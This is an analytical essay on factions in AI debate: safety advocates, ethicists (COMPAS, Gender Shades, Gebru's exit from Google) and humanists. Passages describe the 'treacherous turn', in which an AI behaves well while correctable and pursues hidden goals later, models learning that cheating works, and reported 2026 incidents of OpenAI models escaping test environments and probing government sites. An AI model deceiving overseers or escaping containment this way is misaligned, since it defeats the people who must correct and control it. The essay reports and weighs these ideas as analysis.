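A programmer decides what an ordinary program will do in each circumstance, but developers can't decide this for a neural network. "You only like give it experience and then you get what you get," Bengio said in an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares center their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on the loss of human control. Training rewards results, and a model can produce the rewarded results while having goals slightly different from the intended ones. They compare this with human evolution, which favored ancestors who liked sugar because it fed them, but whose descendants also enjoy sweeteners with no calories. A small mismatch does little harm in a weak system, but as Cosmos Institute summarizes their view, the gap grows with the system's capability until it is fatal.

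Harry Law, who works at the institute, accepts the orthogonality thesis in theory but thinks it gives a misleading picture of the systems companies build. To predict human writing, a model has to represent how moral arguments work and what people praise and condemn. It has therefore absorbed many human values before developers start to shape its conduct, and they are selecting among existing tendencies. Law and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind argue that the classic fears date from the 2010s, when researchers imagined agents that optimized an explicit reward and had no other source of values. Matt Mandel, a colleague of Law's, has run early experiments that support this.

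Safety advocates may answer that a model can represent a value without acting on it. A swindler also needs to know what honest people expect, and the text that teaches a model about human values also teaches it to predict fraud and cruelty. Training has also changed since the first chatbots. Companies now put models through long periods of reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. This is closer to the picture from the 2010s than Law and Krier suggest.

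Law's point is still a reason to think completely alien goals are less likely, which weakens the claim that disaster is almost certain. But it is much less reassuring about a system with mostly human values that has learned that cheating works, since plenty of people with human values have seized power.

### Learning from accidents

Dean Ball and Tyler Cowen would rather learn from AI in use than pass laws based on forecasts. They therefore have to assume that smaller accidents will come before a fatal one and resemble it. Safety advocates doubt this because of what Yudkowsky and Bostrom call the "treacherous turn". A capable system with the wrong goals has good reason to behave well while people can still correct it, and to act on those goals only once they can't. A clean record would therefore not be evidence that the system is safe.

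This kind of argument is very hard to refute because both good and bad behavior fit it. The events of 2026 count somewhat against its strongest version, since agents misbehaved while people could still stop them, and companies tightened their controls in response. Yudkowsky could reply that people notice failures only in systems too weak to hide them. That may be right, but if he counts both visible misconduct and its absence as support, Ball and Cowen's complaint about overconfidence looks fair.

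Critics of precaution have a weaker argument when they say that bad rules are also hard to undo, because legislatures do repeal laws, but nobody can reverse an extinction. That difference justifies some precaution even for people who trust experience more than forecasts, though it doesn't settle how much. Rules that take effect only after tests find a dangerous capability come close to combining the two approaches.

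### Whether one company can stop

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026, *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity*).

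OpenAI is the best counterexample, since it paused twice in the same period. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause on August 18. It came after an unreleased model escaped its testing environment. The second pause began in late September, after an internal research model gained limited access to the internet, and covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company barred internet access for frontier training and added other safeguards before resuming on October 1.

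So a leading company can stop by itself, at least for a few days. That is too short to test the claim about competition, which concerns pauses long enough for a rival to catch up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have recognized the difficulty. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that earlier in September he had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement looked difficult. Governments could remove the competitive pressure by requiring every company to stop at the same time. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

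The pause also shows how far safety advocates' ideas have spread among the people they criticize. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. This is close to the conditional pause many safety advocates want governments to impose. The important difference is that OpenAI itself decided when the danger was serious enough to stop and when it had done enough to resume.

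### How much certainty each policy needs

Superintelligence built with today's methods would lead to catastrophe if three conditions hold: the system will seek power at people's expense unless training prevents it, training fails to prevent it, and people can't recover afterwards. A person who gives each condition a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at a 12.5 percent risk of catastrophe. Giving each a 95 percent chance raises the risk to 86 percent, while giving each a 20 percent chance lowers it to below 1 percent.

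A person can therefore seriously doubt every step and still arrive at a risk of 12.5 percent, which is within the range that the heads of the laboratories give. But under Bostrom's model, launching is already the best choice at 19 percent if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A safety advocate who wants to wait at 12.5 percent then has to appeal to something the model leaves out, such as future generations or the consent of the living.

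Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that any superintelligence built with current techniques will kill everyone. Their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants a worldwide treaty to shut such work down. Yudkowsky dismisses alignment research, model evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as inadequate distractions, and he is open to air strikes on data centers to enforce a ban. Bombing a nuclear power's data center could start a war. A person might accept that risk if extinction were otherwise nearly certain, but it looks far too great if the chance of extinction is 12.5 percent. Bostrom's worries about moratoriums, especially that states would continue in secret, also apply fully to such a ban.

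Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, mainly want institutions in place to oversee AI. In Cosmos Institute's account, they want governments to be ready to license the development of frontier models, order pauses when worrying capabilities appear, enforce security standards and make laboratories spend a third of their research budgets on safety. BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reports that Bengio compared his proposed guardrails to nuclear arms controls. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the two joined 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for an international regulator. Their letter also called on companies to disclose AI breaches publicly.

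Licensing works only if inspectors can tell a safe system from a dangerous one. If systems can hide their goals until it is too late, as Yudkowsky fears, a license would be weak evidence that a system is safe. A safety advocate's choice between licensing and a ban therefore depends heavily on how much they trust the tests. Licensing keeps most of AI's benefits and can begin in one country, but if the tests are bad, only a nearly universal halt would be enough.

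In practice the two positions overlap. PauseAI, an activist group that has protested in San Francisco and London, wants an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a ban on training runs above a set size until researchers have solved alignment. Bengio and Hinton themselves signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

### The quarrel over Anthropic

Anthropic's defenders respond to the same fear by arguing that careful people should be among those who build the technology. According to Justen, they believe that only a company at the frontier can do and apply the research needed to align advanced systems. They also argue that such a company can adopt voluntary commitments that its rivals then feel pressure to match, and can warn governments when danger signs appear across the industry. This view is common around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety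 work now called Coefficient Giving. Many people closer to Yudkowsky see Anthropic as one more company advancing a dangerous technology, and as hypocritical for talking so much about safety while doing so.

Safety advocates disagree most sharply about Anthropic. People who favor a ban and people who favor licensing can at least support the same first steps, such as outside monitoring of the laboratories. But when Anthropic builds a stronger model, one side sees a contribution and the other sees harm, because the model gives the company more influence over rivals and governments but also gives those rivals a reason to hurry.

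The record so far only partly supports the defenders, and it supports their claim about commitments least. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks of its models, and rivals can hardly feel pressure to match a pledge it has dropped. Anthropic has done better at raising the alarm. In June it called for a coordinated way to pause, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later warned the UN Security Council about loss of control. But Bengio, who doesn't run a frontier company, gave the council a very similar speech.

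OpenAI and Anthropic both began as attempts to put advanced AI in better hands, and each added another competitor. That history makes the argument that someone careful should build it first less reassuring than it once was. It doesn't prove that Anthropic has made things worse, because the other companies might have raced just as hard without it.

Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). On September 8 he announced that he was leaving the industry, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million people. He said that the companies' safety work, which he didn't call fake, could not withstand the pressure to move fast. He also said that private companies should not be deciding alone to develop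 technology of this kind.

Coxon gave up his equity to leave, which is good evidence that he was sincere. He is only one researcher, and he worked on pretraining, the stage at which models absorb large amounts of data, so his resignation can't settle whether Anthropic's safety work is adequate. But it shows that the company can lose people who joined for the reason its defenders give.

More surprisingly, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Stanciuc also quotes his admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best.

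Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment with no published calculation behind it. Surveys are a better guide to what researchers in general think. His statement is more useful as evidence of what divides safety advocates. He and Coxon agree that the danger is serious and the problem unsolved, yet only one of them left. A difference in P(doom) would not explain that. They seem to disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside a laboratory or outside it.

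Bengio took Coxon's side on October 8 in an open letter to researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). He grants that staff at the frontier have far more information and resources than the public, and that this is a real reason to stay, but not a sufficient one. He thinks safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that China, or a less scrupulous American company, would otherwise win the race, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

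In the letter, Bengio confesses that he spent years playing down the dangers so that he could keep doing work he loved, and he suspects that others are doing the same. Coxon, quoted in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), had described a slightly different attitude, an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

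The obvious objection to Bengio's advice is that if everyone who worries about safety leaves, the people who remain will worry less. A single departure probably changes little, because the company can hire a replacement. A mass departure could slow a laboratory, but it would also remove the employees best placed to notice and report a problem. Staff also have some influence from inside. Much of the force of the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July came from the frontier company employees who had signed it. The advice is therefore most persuasive for people whose safety work mainly helps to ship products, and least persuasive for those who could stop a release or tell the public about a hazard.

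Bengio also offers them a place at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that stays under human control. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. He therefore has an interest in recruiting, although he had been arguing for this kind of system long before the funding. His letter shows how far the moderate wing has moved. Unlike Yudkowsky, he still wants to build advanced AI, but he no longer expects the frontier companies to make it safe or governments to regulate them in time.

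## Ethicists and the harms already being done

Safety advocates want to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened yet. Ethicists start from harms that have happened, such as a risk score that wrongly marks a defendant as dangerous, or a month of labeling data for which nobody pays the worker. They ask who suffers, who profits and who made the decision. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. AI systems and the companies behind them already harm people.
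2. The harm falls mostly on people with little power, while others take the profit and make the decisions.
3. This is unjust even if AI does more good than harm overall.
4. People chose to build and use the systems this way, so laws, courts and organized workers can make them choose differently.
5. Legislators, researchers and funders should therefore deal with these harms before dangers that may never arrive.

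The third step makes this an argument about justice. Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that the risks and benefits of language technology "do not accrue to the same people". They asked whether it is fair for residents of the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones in Dhivehi, their language. The unfairness would remain even if the total gains exceeded the total losses, as they might, since English speakers vastly outnumber Maldivians.

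The ethicists' concern is different from a general wish for AI to behave well. A hiring tool that keeps out union supporters, as the employer intends, is aligned with the employer, and a more capable version would make the injustice worse. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, warn that "misalignment" can be a euphemism when a biased system denies someone a job or a loan.

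They trace part of the quarrel to moral philosophy. Safety research mostly reflects utilitarian values, which aim at the greatest good for the greatest number, including future generations. Ethicists tend to favor equality or giving priority to the worst-off. Bostrom also appeals to that priority in his case for developing AI quickly, so it doesn't settle the matter alone. An ethicist who disagrees with him has to doubt that the benefits would reach the worst-off.

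### The risk score and the face classifiers

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica tested COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They kept the pretrial cases, matched them to criminal records and checked who had a new arrest within two years. The score predicted this correctly 61 percent of the time, but its errors differed by race.

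| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest, whole group | 51% | 39% |

Northpointe, which sells COMPAS, disputed the analysis. A defender of the score can point to the third row, where a medium or high rating means nearly the same thing for both groups. ProPublica emphasized the first two rows, where Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a medium or high rating.

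Both descriptions are accurate, and no score could have satisfied everyone. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest, v the share of people with bad ratings who go on to a new arrest, and m the share of those with a new arrest whom the score misses. The false alarm rate is then

[p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − v)/v] · (1 − m)

If v and m were the same for both groups, the false alarm rates would still differ because p does. With the figures above, p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so Black defendants would get false alarms about 1.6 times as often as white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. Most of the disparity ProPublica found would therefore appear in any imperfect score that was equally reliable for both groups and missed the same share of reoffenders in each.

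This doesn't clear COMPAS. Someone still has to decide which error matters more, and the harm to an innocent person who stays in jail is very different from the harm to the public when the score misses a reoffender. Arrests depend on police activity as well as crime. If officers patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily, policing accounts for part of the difference in p. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had kept some reoffenders it should have excluded from its two-year data, which inflated the rates of new arrests. The false alarm rates concern only people without a new arrest, so the correction doesn't change them.

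Northpointe calculated the score from 137 questions. ProPublica reported that the company treated the exact calculation as proprietary, so defendants could not see what had raised their rating. An ethicist can object to that regardless of which measure of fairness is right.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined a simpler task in *Gender Shades*. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets were unsuitable because about 80 to 86 percent of the people in them had lighter skin. The two researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The programs made these shares of errors:

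| | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that published only the first column could have presented its product as fit for everyone. Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the test set but accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the mistakes. To check whether lower-quality photographs from the African parliaments explained this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which were comparable in resolution to the European ones and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors on those portraits involved darker-skinned women.

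The study covers software from 2017 and a narrow task, guessing gender, which isn't the same as identifying a suspect. Its method was still useful because anyone could repeat the test and a company could fix the fault by training on more varied faces.

Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 American police departments, which found that officers were more likely to stop Black people and run their faces through recognition software. Police face recognition networks already included at least 117 million Americans. If companies made the software work equally well on every face, this surveillance would become more effective. That would satisfy people who objected only to the error rates, but it might worry those who objected to what the police do with the software even more.

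### Gebru's departure from Google

By 2020 Gebru was co-leading Google's ethical AI team. She wrote the paper on language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. The phrase "stochastic parrots" in its title is also a claim about what such models can do. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarizes the paper's four concerns: the cost of training, the size of the data, the research that companies neglect in favor of larger models, and how easily fluent text fools people.

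The environmental figures were the easiest to attack. The paper cites an estimate that training one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. But that training run included a search for the best design, which used an unusual amount of computing power. Training an ordinary model of the time, Google's BERT, took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. The paper had better evidence in the 300,000-fold growth, over six years, of the computing power used to train the largest models.

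The argument about data in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" has held up better than some of the paper's other claims. When a dataset is too large to document, nobody can check what a model learned from it, and people whom the model harms have little recourse. Bender and Gebru also warned that wrong output can be convincing. In 2017, police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

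Simonite (2021) reconstructed what happened next in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. The paper had passed Google's internal review when an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru in November 2020 to retract it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru offered to remove her name if the company told her who had objected and set up a more transparent review process. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after a period to settle her team. She also emailed a list for women at Google Brain, the company's AI laboratory, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment at once, citing that email.

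Gebru says that Google fired her, and Google says that she resigned. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work on energy efficiency and bias, and that its authors had allowed only a day for review. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by December 15 more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, for taking confidential documents. She had been searching her email for evidence of discrimination.

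Nobody outside Google can be sure how much the paper's quality mattered. But according to Fortune (2020), both sides agree that the company asked Gebru to withdraw it before she left. That is enough to support the ethicists' point about who decides, since a company with a commercial interest in language models could stop its own staff from publishing criticism of them under its name. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where she could study the industry from outside.

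### Workers, surveillance and data centers

Ethicists' recent work concerns power more than faulty software. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025), to which Gebru contributed, is typical. According to Digital Government Hub's summary, it argues that the large technology companies use AI to consolidate their power, and that talk of AGI and of a race between nations hides the harm. In its announcement, which the Social Science Research Council reposted, the institute complains that AI "isn't just being used by us, it's being used on us". It wants antitrust enforcement, stronger unions and regulation.

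Data workers, who label examples and review disturbing material so that models can learn from them, are at the bottom of the industry. Joan Kinyua, who organizes them, says in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that people work a full month, are paid nothing and have nobody to report it to. She adds that discussions of platform work usually focus on delivery riders and Uber drivers and overlook data labelers. That omission matters because the International Labour Organization had scheduled a June 2026 vote on a convention for platform workers.

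DAIR and the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany run the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which workers from many countries investigate their own workplaces. The workers have described psychological, physical and sexual abuse, and efforts to form unions. Workers in rich countries face low wages and traumatic content too. A report by the American union CWA describes long chains of subcontractors that also employ people in the United States.

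On surveillance, DAIR (2025) accuses Amazon of using workplace technology to steal wages, hide labor and evade responsibility. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) says the federal government props up the AI industry's business model by buying its products, particularly for military and surveillance purposes. It also objects that the government is weakening environmental rules and reshaping the electricity system around data centers.

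Data centers have given ethicists a cause with local support. In April 2026 the AI Now Institute published a toolkit for states and towns that want to stop data center expansion. Campaigners at Red Wine & Blue (2026) warn about water, air quality, and the coal and gas plants that stay open to power data centers, and suggest that local governments suspend new construction. After the November elections, the AI Now Institute featured an analysis with a headline stating that Americans had voted down "data centers, AI and oligarchy".

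Most of this evidence comes from advocates and from testimony. Testimony is good evidence that abuses happen and of what they are like for the people involved, but it can't show how common they are or whether AI companies treat workers worse than other industries that subcontract. The Data Workers' Inquiry makes workers its researchers, which brings out facts that a manager wouldn't tell a visiting academic but also makes people with a grievance more likely to take part.

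### Whether warnings of extinction distract

A person can accept all these harms and still think that extinction deserves attention first, or that society can deal with both. The fifth step of the argument therefore needs support. Ethicists usually support it by saying that warnings of extinction draw attention and money away from present harms. In 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply that defends taking the risk seriously, quotes the journal's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

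Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) challenged versions of this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. This would be a distraction only if hype has grown, the talk caused it, and the extra investment made people neglect present harms. Any one of these claims could be false. Investors had plenty of other reasons to fund AI after ChatGPT, and a larger industry might attract more scrutiny. Another version holds that companies steer public debate toward future risks. Swoboda and colleagues reply that OpenAI's agreements with its staff suggest it wanted to restrict discussion of harms of every kind.

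In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect of such narratives on the public in three experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely and serious those outcomes would be.

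The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment they rated it 0.11 points higher, and the margin of error makes a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

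This is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. But participants answered right after reading a few headlines, so the experiments don't measure the effects of years of coverage. Participants could also raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a legislature has limited hours for hearings and a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators as open questions.

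Some legislators are aware of the ethicists' warning. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out catastrophe. A law that covers only the most advanced models could leave a biased hiring tool unregulated. Bristow and colleagues count this among the ways that talk of extinction can benefit companies, which get credit for inviting regulation while their ordinary products escape it. But showing that such a law had displaced another would require evidence that legislators would otherwise have regulated the hiring tool.

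Some of the neglect has other causes. Google and Gebru fell out in 2020, well before warnings of extinction dominated the news. The leader of the Data Workers' Inquiry recalls funders who "nodded politely" until they realized that the Inquiry was not another "responsible AI" project. She wanted workers to be free to name and organize against the companies exploiting them. Foundations that avoid such projects would probably avoid them even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

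### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the division among researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched only one list, and as mixed if it matched both. They classified each researcher the same way, based on all of that person's papers.

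They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations took place within one camp, and that 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two camps. These figures suggest that the camps are almost separate, but both figures need qualifying.

Among the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 27 percent were pure safety, 22 percent pure ethics and 51 percent mixed. The paper's other results imply that the 83.1 percent figure leaves out the mixed authors. Pure safety authors had 73.5 percent of their collaborations within their own camp, and pure ethics authors had 68.2 percent. So for every collaboration between the two camps, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics. That makes 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83.1 percent, without counting any collaboration that involved a mixed author. Specialists do work mostly within their own camp, since random pairing would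 put only about half of their collaborations there, but many of their colleagues don't specialize.

The concentration of links is weaker evidence about the divide than it seems. In the detailed results, the figure applies to authors rather than papers, and the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, whatever their subject. Ethics researchers are also not closely connected to one another. Only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers are linked within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs.

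The keywords can also exaggerate the overlap between the two fields. "Transparency" is on the ethics list, while "AI transparency", "testing" and "validation" are on the safety list. A paper that tests a way to reduce racial bias could count as mixed even if its authors have no interest in the risk of losing control of AI. People who publish more also have more chances to match both lists. The language model removed irrelevant papers, but the labels still came from the keywords. The 51 percent figure probably overstates how many researchers work on both kinds of problem, much as the 83.1 percent figure overstates how many work on only one.

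### What safety advocates say in reply

Bristow and colleagues collected each side's complaints about the other. Safety advocates say that ethicists dismiss the danger with words like "fetish" and "religion" instead of a sound argument. Safety advocates also compare work on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. That comparison assumes that catastrophe is coming, and even a person who puts the risk at 12.5 percent would want present harms addressed for the other 87.5 percent of cases. Ethicists' use of the word "speculative" has a similar problem. It described rogue AI agents fairly in 2023, but much less so after OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026.

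Some ethicists now separate such failures from predictions of extinction. In November 2026 Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, distinguished real safety concerns from extinction claims that she considers unsubstantiated. She pointed to risk assessment, an established field with its own standards and methods. On this view, a company that can't contain its agents has failed at ordinary engineering and should answer for the damage, and nobody has to settle whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

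Engineers complain that ethicists' advice is hard to use because a demand for justice or inclusivity doesn't tell anyone what to change in a model or its training. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument". A programmer told to make the COMPAS score fair, for example, has to choose between conflicting measures of fairness. But *Gender Shades* gave companies a specific fault to fix and a test to show whether they had fixed it. And many of the ethicists' demands are not for engineers. Paying data workers on time requires no change to a model. Bristow and colleagues point out that "alignment" doesn't tell engineers what to change either, because a system might follow people's stated preferences, their interests or their values, and these often differ.

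Bristow and colleagues think it is misleading to divide the debate into two camps. People also disagree about open models, the concentration of corporate power, whether intelligence can be measured and how much choice anyone has over where technology goes, and many hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. The labels "short-term" and "long-term" are also poor, because "short-term" harms such as discrimination will last for the foreseeable future and "long-term" dangers could arrive within a decade. Both sides blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and they support many of the same policies. Jacob Coxon's objection to private companies deciding alone, for example, could have come from an ethicist.

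This argument from examples is a good reason not to guess everything a person believes from one opinion, but it doesn't measure how often people's views cross factional lines. Bristow and colleagues also identify a disagreement that goodwill won't remove. Safety advocates generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents they can't control, while ethicists consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. This disagreement affects how urgent each side thinks the problem is, how it would divide the money, and whether it believes the other is arguing in good faith. Some ethicists have made cooperation conditional on safety advocates admitting that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

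## Humanists and the place of people in an automated world

Humanists worry about what AI could do to people even if it is safe, fair and useful. Suppose an AI system runs a country well. It never deceives anyone, it favors no group, and voters can switch it off whenever they like. It diagnoses illnesses, designs bridges, teaches children, settles disputes and pays everyone a comfortable income. It makes better decisions than people would, so they gradually stop making their own. After two generations nobody needs to decide, learn or work, and nobody knows how the country runs.

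Humanists are the only faction that would still think something had gone badly wrong in an automated world where the AI could be switched off and its benefits were shared fairly. Safety advocates would have little to object to because the off switch worked, and ethicists would have little to object to because the shares were fair. Builders would be delighted, and geopolitical realists would want to know whether a rival state had a better system.

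Humanists argue that deciding, working and understanding are good for people regardless of the results. People mostly keep up these activities because they have to, and a machine that does everything better removes the need. Competition also makes them hard to keep up, since a firm or school that insists on the old way falls behind. A society could therefore lose these activities without anyone choosing to give them up. Humanists conclude that society should limit what it automates, even where a machine would do the job better.

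The weakest part of this argument is the claim that people need what they do to be necessary. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, and people still play chess with enthusiasm. People in the automated country could also study medicine or build bridges for pleasure, though no patient would depend on what they learned. They might keep these activities but lose the experience of being needed. That loss is narrower than the end of all human purpose, and humanists disagree about whether it matters most.

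### Decisions to keep from machines

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they can.

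He conceded that a computer might reach correct decisions in a court or a clinic. But he objected that it would reach them on grounds no human being should accept, because it has not lived a human life. On this view, the defendant or patient loses the judgment of someone who knows what it is like to be in their position.

That loss is real, but people might reasonably accept it. A defendant who expects a harsh or erratic judge could prefer an accurate machine, and it would be odd to make her serve extra months in prison for the sake of human contact. Today's models are also trained on a great deal of human writing about guilt, illness and grief, so the grounds for their decisions are less alien than those of a 1970s program. Weizenbaum's argument is a better reason to let people insist on a human judge than to forbid machine judges.

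He also made an argument about responsibility. When a program grows too large for anyone to understand, the people who act on its output can say that the computer decided. The defendants who could not find out how COMPAS had scored them faced a version of this problem. But a system that gave its real reasons and had an owner liable for its mistakes would largely meet the objection.

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet collection of labeled images helped start the modern boom in AI, is more concerned with how people design AI than with forbidding its use for certain tasks. In a 2018 essay for *The New York Times*, she called for "human-centered" AI that would reflect more of the depth of human intelligence, enhance people instead of replacing them, and take account of its effects on them at every step. Her research group tested depth sensors in hospitals that detect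 whether staff clean their hands. The sensors catch lapses that could infect a patient, but they don't replace the nurses.

The same sensors monitor employees throughout their shifts, and a manager could use the records to discipline them. A design centered on the patient can make the nurse's working day worse. The term "human-centered" doesn't specify which human to favor, so designers also need to ask something like the ethicists' question about who has power over whom.

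Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, applies similar language to far stronger systems. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) proposed systems that each work in a particular domain, have real limits on their autonomy, and "support and grow human roles". He admitted that nobody he had met could give a reassuring explanation of how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. In September 2026 the company released a 37-page draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. In *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, Revell (2026) reported that the code is meant to guide models from 2027 onward.

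Most of this is a safety policy. Humanity can stay in control of AI while most people have nothing left to decide, as in the automated country. In Suleyman's favorite example, Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 percent of a set of very hard published cases, while doctors solved about 20 percent. The doctors worked without colleagues or reference books, so the gap in a real hospital would be smaller. If it stayed large, though, doctors would usually be wrong to overrule the system, and if they never overruled it, their approval would be a formality. Limiting the system to medicine makes it easier to contain but doesn't preserve the doctor's role.

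Other humanists care less about which tasks a machine performs than about whether people chose to hand them over. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* borrows the novelist Neal Stephenson's word for a culture's choices about which technologies to adopt. The Amish, for example, weigh everything from roller skates to power tools against their rule of life. Most societies make such choices without noticing and argue about the ethics afterwards.

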